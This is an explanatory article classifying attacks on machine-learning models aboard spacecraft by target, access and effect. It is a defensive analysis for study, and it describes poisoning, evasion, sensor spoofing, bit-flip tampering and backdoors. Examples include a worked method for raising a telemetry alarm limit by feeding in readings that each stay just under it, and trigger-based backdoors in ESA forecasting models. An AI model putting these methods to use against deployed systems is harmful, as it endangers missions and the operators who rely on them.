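# Attacks on machine learning in spacecraft: classification by target, access and effect

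## Machine learning aboard spacecraft and how it can be attacked

Spacecraft use machine-learning models, which are programs that learn a task from examples, for work that people on the ground once did, such as sorting images, finding a target in a camera's view, and checking temperatures and voltages for signs of a fault. These models are one route to onboard autonomy, in which a spacecraft makes decisions without waiting for instructions from Earth. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) begins the history with Remote Agent, a planning program that used symbolic reasoning and flew on the probe Deep Space 1 in 1998. Statistical classifiers followed on NASA's Earth Observing-1, and the French satellite DEMETER carried a neural network in 2004.

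Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. The field is well developed on Earth, but *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems* (Shigol, Peled and colleagues, 2026) found it largely unexamined for space missions. Most of the existing evidence comes from simulations and ground experiments. Attacks can be classified by target (the component attacked), access (what the attacker must be able to read, change or reach) and effect (the resulting harm). All three depend on where in the space system a model runs and how it got there.

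### One image, from the camera to Earth

In 2025 and 2026, Lupu and colleagues from the California Institute of Technology and The Aerospace Corporation ran twelve experiments aboard an orbiting CubeSat, a small satellite built from ten-centimetre cubes, at an altitude of about 500 kilometres. Like any spacecraft, it has a bus and a payload. The bus keeps the satellite working by supplying power, controlling its attitude (which way it points), communicating by radio, and handling commands and data. The payload, which carries out the mission, was a thermal camera and an NVIDIA Jetson, a commercial computer with a graphics processor.

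During a tracking run, the camera photographs the Moon once or twice a second. On the Jetson, a neural network marks the pixels that belong to the Moon, and a short routine calculates the coordinates of their centre. A Kalman filter, a standard method for smoothing noisy measurements, then estimates where the Moon is and how fast it is drifting across the frame. The result leaves the payload over ROS 2, a system that applications use to exchange messages, and goes to a microcontroller between the Jetson and the satellite's avionics. Engineers call such a message system a software bus, which is unrelated to the spacecraft bus. The microcontroller passes an attitude command to the control board, and reaction wheels, which are spinning masses inside the satellite, turn it until the Moon is near the middle of the picture.

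In the last two runs, in January 2026, the pointing error averaged 7.4 and 13.5 pixels over the first three minutes. Earlier runs went badly, partly because the team had accidentally set a control gain to 2. When the Moon was 10 pixels off centre, the satellite turned by the equivalent of 20 pixels, so it swung back and forth past its target. A loop like this runs without a person approving each command, so a false number anywhere in it, whether from a bug or an adversary, can physically move the spacecraft.

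The ground segment consists of the stations, control centres and data centres that operate a spacecraft and process its data. The uplink carries commands to the spacecraft, and the downlink returns images, logs and telemetry, which measures the spacecraft's own condition. Crosslinks connect satellites to one another. On the bus, a radio subsystem receives commands, and the command and data handling system, which includes processors, memory and data lines, executes them or passes them on. *Cyber Vulnerabilities and Risks of AI Technologies in Space Applications* (Breda, Markova and colleagues, 2022) cites a NASA finding that this command path is the most accessible part of a spacecraft. An intruder can transmit to the satellite directly, subvert whoever holds command authority on the ground, or break into the networks in between.

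Many imaging satellites use a model's output to choose what to send to Earth, rather than to control the spacecraft's movement. *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite* (Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a CubeSat with six cameras and a cloud-detection model. A full image took 6 to 7 megabytes, and the satellite could send down only about 1 megabyte a day, shared among several payloads, so one image would have used the whole link for about a week. If a satellite discards whatever its model labels as cloud, people on Earth may never see the images that the model mislabelled.

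### Training, inference and updates

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs match a set of labelled examples. Inference is the use of the finished model on new input. Training usually happens on the ground before launch, and inference in orbit. The SpIRIT team, for example, trained its network on 76,800 image tiles from Sentinel-2, a pair of European Earth-observation satellites, and then launched it.

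Images taken in orbit differ somewhat from those in the training set, and light, seasons and the sensor itself keep changing, so models need retraining. Conventionally, operators download new images, have people label them, retrain the model on Earth and upload the new weights. SpIRIT had an uplink of about 100 kilobytes a day, so Joukhadar and colleagues left the images in orbit and retrained the model on the satellite. The satellite sent down its model's raw scores with the time and place of each picture. On the ground, the team looked up the cloud cover at 36 points around that place in a weather archive and labelled the picture cloudy if the average exceeded 20%. If the 36 values varied too much, a person looked at a thumbnail instead. From 128 pictures, the team picked the 10 on which the model and the weather labels conflicted most and sent up only the labels for those 10, which the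 satellite used to adjust the last layer of its network.

The update raised the F1 score, which balances missed clouds against false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.871. But the comparison used only 20 images, 17 of them cloudy, and a model that always answered "cloudy" would have scored about 0.92 on that set. Sixteen of the 20 reference labels also came from the weather archive rather than from a person. The spacecraft then failed before it could return more data. The flight showed that such an update can work from end to end, but it provided much less evidence of how good the new model was.

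Lupu and colleagues did more of the learning in orbit. People on Earth labelled 40 Moon images and sent up the labels, which the Jetson used to train the model for 60 passes in about 13 minutes, starting from weights loaded before launch. Other teams update the whole software package. *Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats* (Fayyaz, Yang and El-Khatib, 2026) describes a neural network that detects malicious messages inside a CubeSat. Its developers train it on the ground and deliver improvements as firmware. They tested it on an engineering model, and no public information confirms that it has flown. Updates may therefore be sent as new weights, a few labels or firmware, and any of these could carry false data to the model.

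### What flies and what is still simulated

The established use of machine learning aboard satellites is filtering out cloudy images. The European Space Agency's Phi-Sat-1, a CubeSat launched in 2020, ran a neural network on a low-power vision chip to identify these images, so that the satellite could reserve its downlink for useful ones. Later satellites do more with what they detect. CogniSAT-6, which the company Ubotica launched in 2024, finds ships and can redirect its observations accordingly. In November 2026, the trade publication SatNews reported that Ubotica had gone further and demonstrated autonomous scheduling aboard a satellite (*Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance*).

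Visual navigation with learned models has reached testing in orbit, if the Moon-tracking runs count. Those runs controlled only the satellite's orientation, not its path. Docking and debris removal are much harder for a model because the target is close and may be tumbling.

Satellites have always monitored their own condition through telemetry. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) describes the conventional method as preset thresholds, confirmation times and supervision by operators. Researchers have tried learned detectors on real magnetometer and light-sensor readings from OPS-SAT, a CubeSat that the European Space Agency launched in 2019 as a flying laboratory. OPS-SAT also trained fault-detection models on board. Shigol and colleagues write that in routine operations machine learning still advises the operators and does not diagnose faults by itself, and that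 published accuracy figures are often too high.

An anti-jamming model is meant to recognise interference and move the satellite's transmissions out of its way, but no such model is known to be in use in orbit. Researchers have tested classifiers for this on the ground, and have simulated agents that learn by trial and reward to evade a jammer that adapts in turn. *TinyML-Driven Cybersecurity for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2026), which covers the related problem of detecting radio attacks with very small models, also used computer-generated spectrograms (plots of a signal's frequencies over time).

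Language models now run in orbit too. Starcloud, a company backed by NVIDIA, trained a small one on a data-centre chip aboard a satellite in late 2025. On 16 April 2026 the satellite YAM-9 ran NAVI-Orbital, a system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the company Loft Orbital. The system uses Google's Gemma 3, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. Its developers believe this was the first time such a model had interpreted images entirely on board (*NAVI-Orbital*, 2026). The software has three agents: one coordinates the work, one classifies and summarises images, and one answers operators' questions. Operators give the satellite a new task by uploading a prompt in plain English instead of new software.

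Most of the evidence for the model's performance comes from the ground, where it sorted 7,960 benchmark images with 88% accuracy. ScienceAlert's *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* counted only two live captures in orbit by July 2026, and reported that the developers had not examined what hostile prompts would do. This omission matters more than it would for a filter that detects clouds, because this model receives both instructions and data.

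In October 2026 Google followed with Suncatcher, a prototype satellite running the newer Gemma 4. The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026) describes how engineers sent a prompt during a ground-station pass, received a haiku, and then had the model report the technical status of the payload's systems. SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) describes a test of an "AI pilot" aboard another satellite. These are all demonstrations, and none put a language model in charge of a mission.

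### Attacking a model that nobody can reach

Four kinds of attack recur throughout the literature:

- Data poisoning changes the data a model learns from, so that it learns something the attacker wants.
- Evasion is the choice of an input that makes an unaltered model give a wrong answer.
- Sensor spoofing makes a sensor, or a component that imitates one, report false measurements.
- Model extraction reconstructs a model from its answers to queries.

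None of these is peculiar to space, but being in orbit changes what attackers and defenders can do. *Satellite Intelligence* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing payload of a small low-orbit satellite at 10 to 50 watts, out of a total that rarely exceeds 200. For about 30 minutes of each 90-minute orbit, the satellite is in the Earth's shadow and runs on its battery. Memory ranges from about 1 gigabyte on a CubeSat to 32 on the best-equipped payloads. These limits leave little capacity for a second model to check the first, and Fayyaz and colleagues consider ordinary intrusion detection systems impractical on CubeSats for the same reason. Wasted computation is also harmful in itself, because heavy use of the battery can force a shutdown.

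A low-orbit satellite passes within range of a given ground station only a few times a day, for up to about ten minutes each time. If its model begins to fail just after a pass, an operator with one station may not find out for hours. Signal delay hardly matters at 500 kilometres, where a radio wave takes a few milliseconds to arrive, but a signal to a probe at Mars takes minutes. Kaczmarek (2025), in *AI cybersecurity*, warns that a compromised autonomous system could do damage before anyone on the ground can intervene. Short contacts also hamper attackers who need thousands of answers from a model, because the link is open for only minutes at a time.

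A known weakness in a spacecraft may last as long as the mission, because the hardware does not change after launch and a failed software update can itself disable the spacecraft. Many spacecraft work for more than 15 years. Lupu and colleagues stored a snapshot of the file system as it stood at launch, which the microcontroller can restore. Such a reset could remove tampering that happened in orbit, but it would also restore anything an attacker had planted before launch.

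The limits on computing may ease. *Google’s AI satellite sends first poem from space using onboard chip* (Business Today) reports that Suncatcher generates up to 1 kilowatt, enough to run only one of its four chips at a time, for about 20 minutes. *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX. Faster chips would let spacecraft run better defences on board, but the hardware would still be out of anyone's physical reach.

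### The record of real incidents

As of 5 December 2026, two reviews published this year that cover attacks on satellites, by Shigol and colleagues in February and Fayyaz and colleagues in March, name no publicly confirmed attack on a machine-learning model aboard an operating spacecraft. This doesn't show that none has happened, because a literature review is not a register of incidents. An attack could also be hard to recognise, because radiation flips bits in memory and corrupts calculations, and Kaczmarek points out that the symptoms can resemble those of a cyberattack.

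The confirmed attacks on space systems are of older kinds, and none of those cited by Shigol and colleagues targeted a machine learning model. They cite jamming and spoofing of satellite signals in armed conflicts, and give the hack of the satellite internet provider Viasat as an example of overwhelming networks or ground equipment.

The nearest thing to an attack on onboard machine learning is an experiment in which researchers showed how an intruder could take over the camera software of OPS-SAT by making it load a malicious look-alike of a library it needed. The program then delivered images chosen by the attacker whenever it ran. The researchers used an emulated copy of the payload, not the satellite in orbit, and Fayyaz and colleagues note that the demonstration left open whether the malicious library would come from the ground or be built on board. The experiment did not attack a model,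 but a model that took its images from the camera program would have received whatever the attacker supplied.

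## Classifying an attack by target, access and effect

An exact description of an attack states its target, access and effect. If the false pictures from the OPS-SAT experiment reached a model, the target would be the model's input, the access would be the ability to get a malicious library loaded on the payload computer, and the effect would depend on what the spacecraft did with the pictures. Attacks that share one of these often differ in the other two, so a single label such as "poisoning" or "black-box" omits most of the description.

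### Target

The target is the component that an attack corrupts, disables or steals. It can be any of five things:

- Training data, meaning the examples and their labels. This includes labels that operators send up for retraining.
- The model, meaning its parameters, its code and the settings that govern its training.
- Input, meaning the image, signal or telemetry that the finished model receives. The attacker may alter it before or after the sensor records it.
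- Output, meaning the model's answer on its way to whatever uses it. On the Moon-tracking CubeSat, this would be the message from the Jetson to the microcontroller.
- Computing resources, meaning processor time, memory and energy.

The target of an attack is the component that the attacker acts on directly. Poisoned examples lead to bad weights and then to bad answers, but the target is still the training data. Some attacks, such as backdoors, have two targets. The attacker plants the behaviour through the training data or the model, and later supplies an input that contains the trigger.

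### Access: what attackers can do and what they know

Access covers the attacker's capability (what they can change, query or physically reach) and, separately, their knowledge of the model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a vocabulary for attacks on machine learning as AI 100-2. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive models, which classify or estimate. As of November 2026, NIST had posted corrections to this edition but no newer edition. The capabilities fit the target axis as follows.

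| NIST capability | What it means | Target it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or modifies training examples | Training data |
| Label limit | The attacker cannot choose the labels of those examples | Training data |
| Model control | The attacker changes the parameters, for instance through a malicious update | Model |
| Source code control | The attacker changes the learning program or a library it uses | Model |
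| Testing data control | The attacker alters what the finished model receives | Input |
| Query access | The attacker submits inputs and sees the answers | Model, input or computing resources |

Label limit is a restriction on the attacker. It matters for a satellite like SpIRIT, which received its labels from the ground. An attacker who could only alter the scene below the satellite could not change the labels, but one who controlled the uplink could change them at will.

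The list has no entry for altering a model's output or for physical reach, such as a clear line of sight to a camera. NIST leaves attacks on the platform that hosts a model to older cybersecurity taxonomies. A spacecraft operator has to include them, because an outsider often has to break into the platform, or get close to a sensor, before attacking the model.

Attackers are grouped into three levels by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data, its architecture (how its layers fit together) and its hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send it queries. A gray-box attacker falls anywhere in between, for example knowing the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind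 because they use interfaces that are open for normal use. This is true of a commercial web service, but an onboard model usually responds only to its own spacecraft and operator, so an outsider may be unable to query it.

Attacks of the same type can require different levels of knowledge about the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (Thummala, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) classes poisoning as a white-box attack and evasion as mainly a black-box one, but neither pairing holds in general. In label flipping, the simplest poisoning attack, the attacker gives training examples the wrong labels. This requires control over the labels and some idea of what the model is for, but no knowledge of its internals. Poisoning attacks that alter fewer examples do use such knowledge, to calculate which examples would do the most damage.

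Evasion attacks vary just as much in the access they require. A white-box attacker uses the model's parameters to calculate how to change each pixel. A black-box attacker tries variations and observes the model's outputs, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who can't query the model may train a substitute and develop an attack against it, hoping it also works on the real model. This last method deserves the most attention for spacecraft because the attacker can prepare it without contacting the satellite.

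Two simulations by Thummala and colleagues, run on the ground in NASA's open-source flight software, illustrate the gap between an attacker's capability and knowledge. In one, they emulated an intruder who had breached ground systems and raised a navigation model's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. They present this as a white-box scenario but note that the change does not require white-box access, since learning rates are common in the algorithms that spacecraft use. In the other, malware on the software bus added random noise to footage of a Mars landing, and a crater classifier then failed to find the craters. Adding random noise requires no knowledge of the classifier, but the attacker had to be running code inside the flight software. Conversely, a former employee might know every weight in a model but have no way to alter its input images.

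Even when the target is the model itself, an attacker may be able to change it without being able to read it. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) damaged networks by flipping bits in memory without reading any weights. They needed to know the architecture, so the attack is gray-box. They carried it out on an ordinary computer on Earth, with the attacker's program running on the same machine as the model. This kind of access would matter most for satellites that run software from several parties on one processor.

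### Effect: the model first, then the mission

Vassilev and colleagues give attackers three goals, which serve here as the categories of effect on the model. An integrity violation makes the model perform against its purpose and produce answers that suit the attacker. An availability breakdown denies others timely and reliable use of the model. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information, such as the training data or the model's weights. Security engineers usually call this third category confidentiality, which suits spacecraft better because the secret at risk is more often a design than personal details. For generative models, such as the language model aboard YAM-9, NIST adds misuse, in which someone gets around the developer's restrictions on the model. Within the three categories, misuse is an integrity violation because the model acts against its intended purpose.

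NIST counts poisoning that degrades a model's answers generally as an attack on availability, even if the model still runs and replies on time. Under this definition, poisoning a cloud filter so that it is wrong about every image is an attack on availability, while making it wrong only about images of a particular port is an attack on integrity. The targeted errors are harder to notice because the filter's overall accuracy hardly changes.

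The effect on the mission needs a separate entry because a wrong answer may not harm the mission. Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023) tested this in a simulated rendezvous in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*. Their network estimated a target satellite's position and orientation from camera images, with an average position error of about half a metre without an attack. Simple guidance software used these estimates to steer a chaser spacecraft from 60 metres away to a point 10 metres from the target, with a tolerance of 1 metre. They then altered runs of 5 to 20 consecutive images and counted an attack as successful only if the chaser missed that point.

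Attacks that began at 60 metres mostly failed, probably because the chaser had time to correct itself once the images were clean again. Wang and colleagues conclude that altering more than 15 images in a row at less than 30 metres usually makes the chaser miss, but their results are inconsistent. The weakest alteration never caused a miss. A setting of 0.05, on a scale where 1 distorts the image heavily, usually caused one at close range, but the stronger setting of 0.1 mostly failed there. The same kind of error in the model can therefore be harmless or end the mission, depending on how long it lasts and how close the spacecraft is at the time.

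### Entry point and impact point

NIST's categories don't cover where in a system an attack occurs. On Earth this often matters little, because an attacker may enter and do damage on the same network. *Towards a Systematic Taxonomy of Attacks against Space Infrastructures* (Castanon Remy and Xu, 2025) describes an attack's location by its entry point, where the attacker gets into the space system, and its impact point, where the effect appears. The paper divides the system into a space segment, a ground segment, a user segment (terminals and receivers on Earth) and a link segment (the signals between them), and divides these further into components and modules.

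An attack's entry point and impact point can be the same or far apart. When an operator opens a malicious email, the attack enters through the ground segment and typically affects the spacecraft that the operator controls. Castanon Remy and Xu place both points in the space segment when someone tampers with a satellite's radio before installation. Jamming enters through the radio channel and affects the receiver. A laser that dazzles a satellite's optical receiver has both points at the satellite.

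Operators notice trouble at the impact point but have to shut the attacker out at the entry point, so they need to identify both. For example, a spacecraft may make a strange manoeuvre because an attacker altered its onboard model's training images on a contractor's server. Investigators who examined only the spacecraft would find the camera, processor and network all working as built. Operators who listed only entry points would give the server a low priority because nothing stored on it goes into orbit.

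The scheme has two weaknesses when applied to models. Castanon Remy and Xu concede that they locate some attacks only by segment or component. The camera, the stored frames and the weights may all sit in one payload, so "payload" does not distinguish an attack on the input from an attack on the model. The target axis makes that distinction. It can also be unclear where in a chain of consequences to place the impact point. In their example of false data in a catalogue of orbiting objects, they put both points in the ground segment, although the eventual result may be a collision in space. It is safest to record the first place where the harm appears, then list later consequences under the effect on the mission.

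### One misjudged distance, five attacks

Suppose a servicing spacecraft is approaching a client satellite to refuel it. A camera photographs the client, a neural network estimates the distance, and guidance software sets the closing speed. The network estimates 12 metres when the true distance is 10, so the servicer comes in too fast. In each of the five cases below, the effect on the model is a loss of integrity, the impact point is in the space segment, and the effect on the mission is a danger of collision.

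| Case | Target | What the attacker must be able to do | Knowledge of the model | Entry point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Poisoned training images | Training data | Insert or relabel images before training | Can be none | Ground segment, where the images are stored |
| (b) Pattern on the client | Input, through the scene | Alter the client's surface, most easily before its launch | Detailed, or a good substitute model | The servicer's camera |
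| (c) Light shone into the camera | Input, at the sensor | Reach the camera with a beam at the right moment | Little to disturb the estimate, more to steer it | The servicer's camera |
| (d) Implant that rewrites frames | Input, after capture | Place hardware or software between camera and network | None for crude changes, detailed for subtle ones | The altered component aboard the servicer |
| (e) Altered weights sent with stolen credentials | Model | Log in as an operator and upload a file | At least the architecture and file format | Ground segment, through the operator's account |

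Cases (b), (c) and (d) share a target, so a classification based only on the model would put them in the same row, but they have to be prevented in very different ways. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) separates physical attacks on cameras by where the change is made: in the scene, in light added during the exposure, or on the front of the camera. A change to the scene affects every camera that views it, so a pattern on the client could mislead any servicer with a similar network. Added light works only while the attacker keeps the beam on the camera. In *Space System Threat Models Must Account for Satellite Sensor Spoofing*, Cyr, Long and colleagues (2023) want designers to plan for this kind of sensor spoofing. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* adds a variant in which the attacker damages the lens once and leaves, and a streak then appears whenever a bright light is in view. On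 a spacecraft, the attacker would almost always have to do this before launch.

The table also helps in interpreting experiments. The rendezvous test by Wang and colleagues belongs to case (d), because they used full knowledge of the network to change the pixels of finished images. It shows that an attacker who already controls the frames can make a rendezvous fail by using small visual changes to mislead a distance estimate. It does not show that a painted pattern, as in case (b), would succeed, since the pattern would have to work from many angles, in harsh sunlight and at every distance along the approach. The noise attack by Thummala and colleagues also belongs to case (d), and their altered navigation model belongs to case (e). They call the latter poisoning, but the exact term is model tampering, because they changed a training setting and not the data.

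Different rows of the table call for different remedies. A stored copy of the original weights, like the launch snapshot on the Moon-tracking CubeSat, would undo case (e) but not case (a). A stronger cipher on the uplink would not stop an intruder with valid credentials, or an attack that uses paint on the client or a beam of light. A second distance sensor, such as a laser rangefinder, is the only measure that might expose all five attacks, but only if the guidance software compares the two readings and the attacker has not reached both sensors.

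Case (e) also shows that one incident can have two labels. Stealing the credentials is a conventional intrusion that doesn't depend on machine learning, but uploading altered weights is an attack on a model. If a report recorded only the intrusion, the operator would change the passwords and leave the altered weights on the spacecraft.

### Faults, conventional attacks and attacks on models

Vassilev and colleagues describe adversarial machine learning as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learning systems. They exclude design flaws and other failures that happen without an adversary, as well as attacks that more closely resemble traditional ones. This suggests that an event counts as an attack on machine learning if someone acted deliberately and chose the action, or refined it by trial, for its effect on the model's learned behaviour. If nobody acted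 deliberately, the event is a fault. If someone did, but didn't choose or refine the action for that effect, it is a conventional attack.

A bit flip can be an attack or a fault, depending on whether someone caused it. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, note that the commodity memory in small satellites typically has no error correction, which leaves a network's stored weights exposed to radiation. One particle can upset several neighbouring cells, and about a third of the strikes in their simulations did so. These upsets are faults, however badly the network performs afterwards, because nobody caused them.

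Deliberate bit flips can do far more damage than random ones. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, searched the 93 million bits of an image classifier for those that would do the most damage if flipped. Flipping thirteen chosen bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while 100 random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point. The attack meets the second condition and counts as model tampering, even though corrupting memory is also an ordinary hardware attack that would harm any program. The choice of bits caused nearly all the damage, and that choice came from an analysis of the network. The attack fits NIST's scheme a little awkwardly, because the scheme has a capability called model control but assigns model poisoning to the training stage, and these flips change a network that is already trained and in use.

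The size of the damage doesn't show whether a bit flip was accidental or deliberate. Abumandour and colleagues found that networks stored in compressed form keep a few small groups of parameters at high precision, and that flips there do far more harm than elsewhere. In one classifier, a single random flip in such a group typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while a flip in the ordinary weights typically had no effect. Across the six image and audio networks they examined, the ordinary weights held between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits. A stray particle will therefore usually cause a harmless flip, but could occasionally do as much damage as an attacker. A cluster of neighbouring flips is weak evidence of an attack, since one particle can cause it. Repeated flips confined to the sensitive groups would be much more suspicious.

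The cause of a memory error may not matter for repairing it. *SANAI* (2026) presents a method for protecting weights that models memory errors regardless of cause and covers both random and adversarial bit flips. The cause does affect what the operator should do next, because restoring the weights is enough after a particle strike, but an attacker can corrupt them again.

Attackers can also use radiation deliberately. Castanon Remy and Xu include high-altitude nuclear explosions and particle beams among the attacks meant to disrupt spacecraft. If one of these corrupted a network's weights along with everything else on board, the attack would meet the first condition but not the second, because the attacker aimed at the electronics and would have done the same to a satellite with no model. It would therefore be a conventional attack.

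Ordinary jamming is a conventional attack, even if it has a side effect on a model. A jammer floods a channel with noise so that the receiver cannot recover the signal. Suppose the satellite has a learned classifier for interference, and the noise happens to resemble something harmless in its training data, so the satellite stays on the blocked channel. The classifier has failed during a deliberate attack, but the jammer did nothing that depended on it. The attack becomes evasion if the jammer shapes the noise to make the classifier mislabel it.

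Some cases in between are harder to classify. Castanon Remy and Xu describe an adaptive jammer that listens to its victim and shifts frequency in response. This is conventional jamming if the victim's radio hops between channels by a fixed rule. But if a learned policy chooses the next channel, a jammer that tries different patterns and keeps those that drive the satellite into bad channels is exploiting the policy. That should count as a black-box attack on the model because its success depends on learned behaviour, whether or not the operator knows that a model is involved or understands why the attack works.

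The same distinction applies to training data. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025), a competition proposal developed with engineers at the European Space Agency's operations centre, identifies the poisoning of telemetry models as one of the main threats. It adds that "poisoning" may also come from gradual drift in the data, new sequences of commands or a change of mission phase. By the test above these are faults, and it's better to reserve the word poisoning for deliberate acts. If a jammer only wants to block a link but also spoils recordings used for training, the damage to the model is accidental too. If the jammer transmits because they expect the operator to retrain on those recordings, it is data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues cite a similar attack on industrial plants, where intrusion detectors are routinely retrained. Attackers could imitate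 the signals of corrupted sensors so that the retrained detector would accept a real attack as normal.

An operator often won't know the intent behind an event, and sometimes won't know whether there was an adversary. The operator can still record the target and effect from the physical evidence and mark the cause as unknown. Shigol and colleagues list cosmic radiation, jamming and adversarial inputs in one threat table, which is reasonable for a risk assessment because a mission has to survive all of them. But a count of attacks on models has to exclude radiation and any jamming that was not aimed at a model.

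## Poisoned training data and tampered models

Data poisoning and model tampering can leave a spacecraft with equally faulty models, but they require different repairs. An operator can repair a model with altered weights by retraining it on the same data, but if the attacker altered the data, retraining on it brings the fault back.

### What the attacker has to change

Suppose a satellite uses a model to discard cloudy images, and an attacker wants it to throw away pictures of a particular port. There are four ways to do this:

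| Attack | What the attacker changes | What can stay as it was | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | The labels of training images | The images and the model | Clear pictures of the port go into training with the label "cloudy" |
| Clean-label poisoning | The training images | The labels, which are still correct | Slightly altered pictures of cloud, labelled "cloudy", make the model confuse the port with cloud |
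| Backdoor | The training data or the model, and usually a later input | The model's behaviour on ordinary images | A marking on a roof in the port makes the model answer "cloudy" |
| Model tampering | The weights, code or training settings | The training data | An intruder uploads different weights |

*FedGreed* (2025) tests a form of label flipping that reverses the order of the classes, so that with ten classes numbered 0 to 9, every 0 becomes a 9 and every 1 an 8. With two classes, the labels swap. An attacker who controlled the uplink to SpIRIT, the CubeSat that retrained its cloud detector in orbit, would have had to change at most ten labels to corrupt the detector. Because the team took labels from a weather archive wherever it could, an attacker might have achieved the same effect by falsifying cloud figures in the archive, without access to the satellite or its radio link.

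Clean-label poisoning suits an attacker who can supply training images but cannot label them. Each image must look right to the person labelling it but contain details that push the model towards the wrong answer. The attacker usually needs some knowledge of the model, or a good substitute model to practise on.

A report of a backdoor should say whether the attacker planted it through labels, images or weights, because the repair depends on it.

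### Moving an alarm limit

A simple telemetry alarm shows how false data changes a model. Suppose it sounds when a temperature reaches the mean of its training readings plus three standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings spread around the mean). With 1,000 readings, a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 1, the alarm sounds at 23.

An attacker now adds 50 readings of 28 to the archive, and the operator retrains the alarm. The mean rises to (1,000 × 20 + 50 × 28) / 1,050, or about 20.38. The standard deviation rises much more, to about 1.96, because its formula squares each reading's distance from the mean, which gives extreme values great weight. The new limit is 20.38 + 3 × 1.96, or about 26.3. A part that overheats to 26 no longer sets off the alarm.

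Filtering easily stops this version of the attack. The false readings lie eight standard deviations above the old mean, so an operator can remove all 50 before retraining by discarding everything above the current limit. Statistics that are less sensitive to extremes also help. If the operator had calculated the limit from the median and the median distance to it, the same 50 readings would have moved the limit only to about 23.2.

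But an attacker who expects a filter can keep each false reading just below its limit. If the attacker adds 50 readings of 22.9, none of them triggers the alarm, and retraining raises the limit to 23.6. The attacker can then add 50 readings of 23.5, which raise the limit to 24.3. Three more rounds raise it to 25.0, 25.9 and 26.8, even though every false reading was below the limit in force when it arrived.

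This calculation assumes that no genuine readings arrive in the meantime. If they do, the result depends on the attacker's share of the data. An attacker who supplies 5% of the readings and always stays just under the limit can raise this alarm to at most about 24.2, because the genuine readings offset the attacker's. An attacker who supplies 10% or more can raise it indefinitely. A filter is therefore still useful against slow drift if the attacker controls only a small part of the telemetry.

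How long a detector keeps old readings also affects how easily an attacker can poison it. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) examines detectors that flag whatever lies too far from the centre of their training data, and that operators must retrain regularly because conditions change. Some keep every reading. Others keep only the latest *n*, so that each new reading *x* replaces an old one *xᵢ* and moves the centre by (*x* − *xᵢ*)/*n*, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) explains. If a detector keeps everything, each false reading moves the centre less than the one before, so the attacker needs more and more of them to shift it the same distance. With a sliding window, genuine readings drop out, and each further shift takes roughly the same number of false readings. Operators still have good reason to use a window, because a sensor that has aged for five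 years no longer behaves as it did at launch.

An operator can also compare each new limit with the one set at launch, not only with the previous one. This would reveal the drift in the example, but it would also flag genuine ageing, so an engineer would have to decide which had occurred.

### The Trojan Horse Hunt

Forecasting models predict a spacecraft's telemetry hours or days ahead so that controllers can anticipate problems. In 2025 the European Space Agency (ESA) ran a public competition, the Trojan Horse Hunt, on finding backdoors in such models. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* explains that attackers could intercept telemetry on its way to the operator or alter it on a server, and that every retraining gives them another opportunity. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, describe how the organisers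 made the models and how 217 teams performed.

The organisers took three telemetry channels from 14 years of a real ESA mission, averaged them into ten-minute steps, and trained a clean model with about 12.7 million parameters. The model takes in 400 steps, just under three days, and forecasts the next 400. It uses the N-HiTS design, which ESA's operations centre is considering for operational use.

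The organisers then made 45 copies by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on further data. For 44 of them, they added a short pattern, the trigger, to part of the telemetry once every 400 steps. The poisoned part used for training amounted to one thirtieth of the original data. Each trigger lasted 75 steps, or 12.5 hours. When a poisoned model finds its trigger in recent telemetry, it adds a copy of the trigger to its forecast:

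*f*(poisoned model, *X* + *T*) ≈ *f*(clean model, *X*) + *T*

Here *X* is the recent telemetry and *T* is the trigger. Without the trigger, the two models' forecasts are almost identical, so ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor.

Kotowski and colleagues warn that an attacker could choose as a trigger a pattern that appears in the telemetry during a particular manoeuvre, causing the model to forecast the same event repeatedly. At worst, the spacecraft might repeatedly enter safe mode, a minimal operating state used after a fault. Because routine operations would produce the trigger naturally, the attacker would need access to the training data but not to the later telemetry. The competition ran on ordinary computers on the ground and did not test how controllers or a spacecraft would respond to a false forecast.

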